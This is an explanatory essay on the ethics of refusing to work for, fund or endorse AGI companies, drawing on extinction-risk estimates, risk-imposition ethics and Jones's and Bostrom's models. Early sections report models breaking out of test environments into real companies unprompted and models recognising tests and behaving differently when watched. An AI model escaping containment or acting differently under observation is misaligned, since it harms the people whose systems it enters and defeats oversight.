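# Should individuals refuse to support AGI projects? Complicity in risky AI development

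## What does it mean to refuse to support an AGI project?

Several companies are trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human ability in all areas, and some of the people who work for them say that the result could kill everyone. Refusing to support such a project means declining or ceasing, for moral reasons, to work for it, fund it, buy from it or endorse it. The question of whether people who take the danger seriously may, should or must refuse applies first to engineers, but also to investors, customers and anyone whose endorsement a company wants.

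Believing that AI could be catastrophic does not by itself settle whether to work at an AI company. Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon both took the danger seriously but made opposite choices about Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined the company in November 2025 even though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Coxon, who had done research on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

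### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks and calls such a system hypothetical. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models from 0 to 100 percent on cognitive tests like those psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general. The exact definition matters little to the ethics of refusal, because people like Coxon fear a system that nobody can control,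 and a company could build one before anyone agrees to call it AGI.

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in its 2024 update, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The four leaders are AGI projects because, according to the guide, they were all aiming directly at powerful general AI.

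Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but never again govern themselves, for instance because an AI system holds power and cannot be removed.

### Why some builders fear what they are building

Engineers train a large AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The score only approximates what they want. A model may learn to score well without doing what they intended, or it may learn a goal that fits the training data but produces unintended behaviour in new circumstances. Either fault is a nuisance in a chatbot, but in a system that plans better than its overseers, breaks into computers and acquires money, it could leave people with no clear way to regain control. Alignment is the work of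 preventing this by making a model act on human intentions. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that researchers have no reliable way to do it, only methods that nudge models towards better behaviour. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being instructed to.

Good test results are less reassuring than they used to be. Coxon said in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now recognise tests and reason about them, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Coxon also worried about recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explains as AI that automatically improves its own capabilities. If that happened quickly, people could have months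 or less, rather than years, to find and correct a bad goal.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan compared this with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question mentioned loss of control. These are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, but they show that the worry extends well beyond Coxon.

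One indicator of how close such a system is is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long human testers need for the same task. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

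AI is already speeding up AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined this inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

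Other experts are less alarmed by the same record. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argue that the break-ins call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree about how severe the risks may become, and the report includes a plateau near early-2026 capabilities among its plausible scenarios for 2030. Readers who share the calmer view will find most arguments for refusal weak, though lesser harms might still give them reasons to refuse.

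### Ways to support a project and ways to refuse

Support takes more forms than employment.

| Form of support | Examples | What the project gains |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | Larger training runs, better algorithms and data | More powerful models |
| Safety work | Alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft | Less dangerous models, and sometimes more useful ones |
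| Other jobs | Sales, marketing, design, communications | Revenue, investors, reputation |
| Investment | Buying and holding shares | Capital, a higher valuation |
| Donations | Gifts to a nonprofit that builds AI | Money that it need not repay |
| Purchases | Subscriptions, products that run on a company's models | Revenue and wider use |
| Endorsement | Public praise, a seat on an advisory board | Trust |

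Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful, while safety work aims to make them less likely to cause catastrophe. 80,000 Hours judges that most jobs at frontier companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI, whatever the job title. A good salesperson, for example, brings in money that pays for the next model. Among technical jobs, 80,000 Hours expects building larger models to speed up progress most, and fine-tuning models or building applications to speed it up less.

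Some safety research also advances capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, is widely considered an alignment technique. It also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues the opposite about such research inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because techniques for inspecting and aligning models help the companies turn them into products, and findings about dangerous abilities can inspire other researchers to build them. A safety researcher therefore cannot assume that the job is harmless.

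People outside the companies face a similar problem. Andy Matuschak, a designer, wanted AGI to be built, but more slowly and carefully, and had started to have ideas for systems that would use language models. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), Matuschak asked whether designing such systems, or even discussing them publicly, would increase the danger, and whether the harm would be great enough to create a duty to stop. Investing in AGI development has also become easier for ordinary savers, now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

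Refusal takes as many forms as support. Someone may turn down a job offer, refuse a particular task while keeping the job, or resign. An investor can divest, a customer can boycott, and a well-known scientist can decline to lend their name. These acts differ in what they withhold and what they communicate to others. Any resignation removes one person's labour, but a public one also adds testimony and sometimes an appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon, who quit Anthropic, urged other staff to rethink their work. Refusal also depends on motive, so a researcher who leaves for better pay has not refused to support the project, even though the company loses just as much labour.

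Few people who refuse to support an AGI project refuse every form of support. A safety researcher may decline all capabilities work and still draw a salary from the company, and a programmer who would never apply to OpenAI may pay for its models every month. Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic but, according to Axios, still had equity in OpenAI. Refusing selectively doesn't prove hypocrisy, but an argument for refusing one form of support must also explain why it applies to the others.

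### Four verdicts

Arguments about refusal tend to run on the word "ethical", which hides at least four different verdicts.

The weakest claim is that refusal is *permitted*, meaning that a person who refuses does nothing wrong. Hardly anyone disputes this, because nobody owes a company labour or savings they haven't promised it.

A stronger verdict is that refusal is *admirable*. On this view, refusing deserves praise, but failing to refuse isn't wrong. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning beyond the call of duty. Much of the public response to Coxon was of this kind. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), for example, dwells on the equity that Coxon gave up in order to speak. But its title implies more than praise. If good people refuse to do bad things and this work is a bad thing, then everyone who stays is doing wrong. Refusal then becomes a duty, without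 any argument for why it is required rather than just admirable.

Refusal is *required* if failing to refuse is wrong. In the exchange around *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online plea to quit, one participant called advancing AI capabilities now immoral and undemocratic. A requirement can also be narrower. 80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, but does not think the rule decisive in every case. That amounts to a presumption against certain jobs, and it does not rule out other jobs at the same company.

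The last verdict is that refusal is a *mistake*. Some people hold this view because they think the danger is small and refusers give up a chance to do useful work, while others fear catastrophe and think that leaving makes it more likely. In the same online exchange, one participant put the chance that AI kills everyone above one half but still advised worried staff to stay, arguing that their replacements would do nearly the same work and care far less about the risk.

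Debaters talk past one another because these verdicts overlap. A refusal must be permitted to be admirable, but a permitted refusal can still be a mistake, as when someone turns down the job in which they would have done the most good. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued randomly assigned sides of whether working at an AI capabilities company is ethical, and Ben's opening claim was that it sometimes is. Someone could accept that claim and still think that most people in most such jobs should leave. Similarly, someone can praise Coxon for leaving without implying that Carlsmith is wrong to work at Anthropic, and any good Carlsmith does there does not show that Coxon should have stayed.

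The person's beliefs also matter. An engineer who looks into the danger honestly and finds it negligible may be blameless for joining, even if the danger turns out to be real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent needs a different defence.

### What a duty to refuse has to establish

Of the four verdicts, the claim that refusal is required carries the heaviest burden. It has to get past five questions.

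*Is the project wrong?* If the company does nothing wrong, the people who help it are not complicit in a wrong. Critics usually charge that the company exposes billions of people to a risk of death they never agreed to. Doubters reply that the risk is negligible. Defenders of the company may accept the risk but make the race argument, that a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful ones will otherwise. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in roughly these terms, and Marks said the companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

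*Does my help implicate me?* If the project is wrong, the researcher who trains the model, the cook in the company canteen and the customer with a monthly subscription all contribute to it, but few people would blame them equally. Theories of complicity, which is moral responsibility for one's part in a wrong that others commit, offer explanations of the difference.

*Does my choice matter?* If an equally able candidate would take the job instead, refusing it may not reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours doubts that the replacement would be equally able, since a company presumably expects better work from the applicant it chooses than from the runner-up. The guide adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it. Strict consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they cannot consider a refusal that changes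 nothing a duty. People who think it is always wrong to take part in wrongdoing don't need to settle whether they would be replaced.

*Could I do more good inside?* This question concerns the good that staying would do, whereas the question about replacement concerns the harm that leaving would prevent. Carlsmith joined Anthropic largely because he thought he could do more good there. Insiders may have stronger models to study, more computing power and easier access to decision-makers. But they also work among colleagues who believe in the project, and some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that this can change a person's mind for reasons the person would not endorse beforehand.

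*What would I give up by refusing?* Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares vested. Matuschak thought that avoiding language models might more or less end a career. Most moral outlooks excuse people from some duties when the sacrifice is large enough, and they more readily excuse failing to help than taking part in harm. Whether a sacrifice excuses someone from refusing therefore depends partly on the answers to the earlier questions. A large sacrifice counts only against the claim that refusal is required, and it usually makes refusal more admirable.

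## Is it wrong to build AI that might kill everyone alive today?

A company's decision to build AI that might kill everyone would be the principal wrong, the act in which helpers may be complicit. Some critics object mainly on behalf of people not yet born, but an objection that counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive would, if sound, be enough to show that the decision is wrong. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how likely the catastrophe is, whether a company may impose such a risk on people without their permission, and what those people stand to gain.

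### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

People who work or have worked at the leading AI companies give high estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50 percent with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI,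 who reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are not directly comparable, because Amodei's includes disasters that leave survivors and Williams's is conditional. Outsiders also cannot check how any of them was reached.

Surveys include people who have taken less of a public position. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. These figures include outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, so the figures for extinction alone should be lower.

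Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and reported the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, with a median of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the fourth. Similar answers across wordings make it less likely that one leading phrase produced the result, but they don't show that researchers are good at forecasting an unprecedented event.

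*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked an open question about their biggest worry, most did not name an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 percent saw more risks. These answers are calmer than the AI Impacts figures but compatible with them, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can worry most about disinformation, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still give extinction a 5 percent chance. The London team gathered its answers in the summer of 2024, before much of the progress that alarms people now.

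More recent work suggests greater concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Five areas, including AI's dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10 percent even with practical countermeasures. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their preference shows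 a desire for more caution, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The surveys and statements establish only that a figure of 5 or 10 percent is ordinary among informed people.

### If the sceptics are right

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the danger of extinction is much smaller than that. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written the day after Coxon resigned, he points out that the systems people fear are ordinary programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and carry out the answer. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. He thinks the real hazard comes from a narrow class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, run on models with their safeguards removed, and leave running for days with few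 checks and no supervision. Companies could stop building those agents, he argues, and keep nearly everything customers like.

The part of this argument about limited ability quickly became outdated. Within weeks, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results produced with AI, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes the fears that followed among mathematicians. But skill at mathematics does not show that a model would pursue its own goals or could defeat human control, so Newport's conclusion could still hold without this premise.

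Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on limits to what models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked because organisations had to adapt and satisfy regulators. They argue that ability is not the same as power, and that companies would not hand important decisions to a system that had not proved reliable in less important ones. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, in the sense that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI. Their argument is strongest against scenarios in which people carelessly hand over power, and weaker against the recent break-ins, in which models gained unauthorised access to real companies.

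If the sceptics are right, AI companies are not gambling with everyone's life, and nobody has a duty to refuse on that ground. Newport still called a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products a good start, because unsupervised agents with powerful tools can do great damage without being superintelligent.

Builders who believe in a danger that does not exist can still act wrongly. A man who fires a gun at a stranger, thinking there is a one in ten chance it is loaded, acts badly even if it turns out to be empty. Executives who sincerely put the risk at 10 percent and keep building are open to the same criticism. But an employee who rightly does not share their belief has endangered nobody by helping them.

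Most people can't be sure that the sceptics are right, and even a small doubt matters when the stakes are this large. Someone who is 95 percent confident that there is no risk, but would put the risk at 10 percent if that were wrong, should act on an overall risk of 0.5 percent. That amounts to 41 million expected deaths.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive comes to 820 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die from all causes in 13 years. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, but the average makes it possible to compare the risk of extinction with more familiar dangers.

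Regulators tolerate much less risk from other technologies. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 in 95 per year for every person on Earth, roughly a hundred times that limit. The agency also proposed treating the risk of an accident that would kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable if it exceeded 1 in 5,000 per year. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Medicine is the main exception. Some operations kill several patients in every hundred, but those patients are ill, expect to benefit and have agreed to the risk.

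Adding up expected deaths may also miss what is wrong with endangering someone. If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be exposed to the risk of death. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a right against every risk, however slight, would rule out many ordinary activities, such as driving. Sven Ove Hansson's answer, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being able to drive. AI development fits this description badly. A farmer in Malawi faces the same extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, but has no claim on the profits and imposes no comparable danger in return. The farmer might still gain a great deal if AI brought cheap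 cures, but no arrangement guarantees this.

Consent would remove much of the difficulty, as it does in surgery. But no company could get consent from 8.2 billion people, and requiring it would let any one person veto every new technology. Societies usually settle for authorisation by a government or regulator that answers to the people at risk. No legislature has knowingly accepted a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction on its citizens' behalf, and none could accept it for other countries. Informed people might not agree to the risk either. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners, who have professional reasons to value American leadership in AI. For 61 percent of them, the chance of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level at which they would question pushing on to maintain that leadership.

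Contractualists judge an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule it follows, a test T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). They disagree about how to apply it to risk. For example, a vaccine might protect against a serious disease but kill one recipient in a million. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging the vaccine by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. Everyone's prospects are better with the vaccine than without it, so nobody has good reason to reject it. Sophia Reibetanz, in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), gives more weight to how people actually fare, which is the *ex post* view. If everyone on Earth took the vaccine, about 8,200 people would die, and on this view each of them has a complaint about losing their life, however good their odds looked beforehand.

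The two views differ less when either everyone dies or no one does. With the vaccine, each person's risk is tiny but it is almost certain that somebody will die. With extinction, the chance that somebody dies and the chance that any particular person dies are the same 10 percent, so a contractualist who discounts complaints for improbability will discount them equally on either view. Both views still give grounds for objecting to the builders' gamble. If we judge it beforehand, it must be good for each person separately, and it may be good for a dying patient but bad for a healthy child. If we judge it afterwards and it has failed, there are no survivors, so we can't weigh their gains against the deaths as we can with the vaccine.

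### How much risk could growth and longer lives justify?

The case for building such AI rests on what people would gain if it went well. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk those gains could justify.

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Jones invented the risk figure for illustration. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. To compare the two, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Society should stop once that multiple equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 in this example. It should therefore keep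 running the AI until growing wealth has raised the value of a year of life from six times yearly consumption to ten.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and humanity has faced a one in three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, extra wealth matters much less to people who already have plenty, so society should stop after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a cumulative risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk doubles to 2 percent, society should stop once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so society should never switch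 the AI on.

In the second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI, instead of every year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction at which adopting the AI still raises expected welfare. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate from other causes, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In others, a "singularity" immediately makes consumption infinite.

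| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent, whether the gamble is justified depends on gamma and on whether AI would extend lives. With gamma at 2 or 3, no amount of wealth justifies the gamble, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Adding a century to everyone's life does justify it, since years of life gained and lost are measured in the same units. Jones finds the near-certain acceptance of risk in the top row unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with gamma above 1. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they might reasonably accept a bet that richer people would refuse.

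The model also gives weight to people born later. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk in the singularity case falls to about 3 percent at gamma 2 if lives stay the same length, but rises above 90 percent if AI lengthens them. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, an assumption many people would reject. Treating extinction as worse would lower all the cutoffs.

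### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks developing AI is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

In the first calculation, an average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the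 remaining 40, the limit would be about 33 percent.

Even people who accept the operation may want to wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom next asks how long to delay. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying of other causes. The model sets their death rate at 2.5 percent a year, to match 40 remaining years of life, although the actual rate is below 1 percent. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

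*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or no delay if that comes out negative. Start with a 10 percent risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then on the model's death rate the first year of waiting saves about one life in a hundred in expectation and costs more than two, so it is best to launch at once. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best delay is about a year and a half, and the risk at launch falls to about 3.4 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of more than nine years and a launch at a risk of about 19 percent.

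Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Valuing distant years less, or being more cautious about gambling with one's remaining life, generally lengthens the best delay, though if AGI would improve the quality of life enough, valuing distant years less can instead be a reason to hurry. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor shortens the delay, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Safety work probably goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

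Bostrom does not present this as a policy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations, and warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects. When a critic on LessWrong complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that it was one part of a more plausible view, not a stance to endorse all things considered. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written widely on AI risk, reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he has a personal stake in the years that Bostrom wants to save.

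In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. An AI that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then pass the first test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would compare that to operating on a patient. The later versions of the model soften this result by accounting for risk aversion and giving priority to the worse off, but average life expectancy alone cannot show that a gamble is fair to the people who lose it.

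### Can benefits justify a gamble that nobody agreed to?

William Saunders spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI before resigning, and came away wanting rules that would still work if the people following them had misjudged the situation. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The benefits should exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. Saunders also wants the benefits examined as rigorously as the dangers, and the case checked by independent reviewers. Some scientists had feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

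Bostrom's figures seem to pass the tenfold test easily. At a 10 percent risk, the average person would lose 4 expected years and gain more than 1,200. But if success adds only 20 years of life, the expected gain is 18 years, which is less than five times the loss and fails the test. The result therefore depends on how many years success would add, which is the assumption with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would cure ageing or that its owners would share the cure, while there is direct evidence that developers cannot yet make models reliably behave as intended. Saunders ranks kinds of safety evidence from mathematical proof down to impressions, and considers it unacceptably risky to patch a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause.

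Even certain benefits might not be enough to justify the risk. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto people he cannot consult. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold leaves the injured man far better off, yet he seems to have a fair complaint. Shiffrin's explanation is that we may harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks someone's arm to pull them from a wreck, but not merely to make them better off. By that standard, no amount of wealth can justify the gamble on AI. Saving people from death might justify it, which is why it matters so much to the argument that Bostrom compares the gamble to surgery rather than roulette.

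Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because they cannot ask and the patient would die before waking. A surgeon who could ask but went ahead without doing so, and who stood to profit from the operation, would do wrong even if the odds were good. Humanity can be consulted about AI. Governments can hold debates, commission independent reviews and set limits, and the delay need not be long by the standards of Bostrom's own model. Under Saunders's first principle, the decision should rest with as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow, and should at the very least involve people with no large fortune or power at stake in it.

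The companies can still make the race argument, but it bears only on whether one company's restraint would make people safer. It doesn't show that those people have agreed to the risk. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 or 10 percent, there is a strong case that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each do wrong if they press on towards superintelligence on their own authority. The case is weaker for someone who is confident that AI will soon defeat ageing and that most people would accept the risk, and it mostly fails for someone who has good reason to put the risk far below 1 in 1,000.

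## What do we owe future generations?

If the builders' gamble failed, it would kill everyone now alive and prevent any future generations. Many philosophers think the second loss is greater. The best-known argument is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. At today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill only 82 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because extinction would also end humanity's future. The Earth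 should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of the first war could rebuild, nearly all of human history would still lie ahead of them.

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a survey in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80 percent of humanity. Most participants ranked extinction worst, but fewer than a quarter of the first group thought the difference between the lesser catastrophe and extinction was the greater one.

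Parfit's view can appeal to people who disagree about what matters. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would see extinction as the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. But neither group has yet identified anyone who would be wronged by not being born.

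### Choices that decide who is born

People do not fall outside morality just because they are born later. In Parfit's essay *The Further Future*, a landowner who leaves a man-trap lying about is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not yet exist when the landowner left the trap.

In the essay's second, harder case, a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so by then the victims are people who would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the choice was not worse for them than the alternative. This is the non-identity problem. Parfit was sure that there must be an objection to the risky policy but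 never found the principle behind it in *Reasons and Persons*. He suggested concealing the problem from officials deciding on nuclear energy, because they would choose better if they falsely believed that the risky policy went against the victims' interests.

The same puzzle arises if AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Children born into that world would owe their existence to the reckless launch that produced it. But they would exist and could say what was bad about their lives, whereas extinction would leave nobody to complain. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, illustrates the difficulty with a third child whom a parent could have had but never did. It is hard to see how the parent has wronged that child. Roberts also describes an antinatalist position on which choosing extinction would be obligatory, even if future people would be happy and harm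 no one.

Parfit offered a way to resist that conclusion. If saving a baby's life just after it began can benefit the baby, starting that life might too. He suggested that existing can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been bad for them. This gives some reason to welcome future lives, but Parfit expressly made no claim on behalf of merely possible people. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) goes further, arguing that possible people may have claims.

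### Why a total view favours safety over speed

On total views, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter whose it is, so a happy life that never begins is a loss even though there is no victim.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second's delay in settling the region forgoes more than 10 trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years at a steady size, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, and cutting extinction risk by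 one percentage point would make up for that loss. Bostrom also recognised that counting only present people favours speed instead.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) extended the argument to how societies spend money and how individuals choose careers. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their lowest estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion, or 10 billion per century for a million years, all on Earth. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious computers, is 10 billion times higher.

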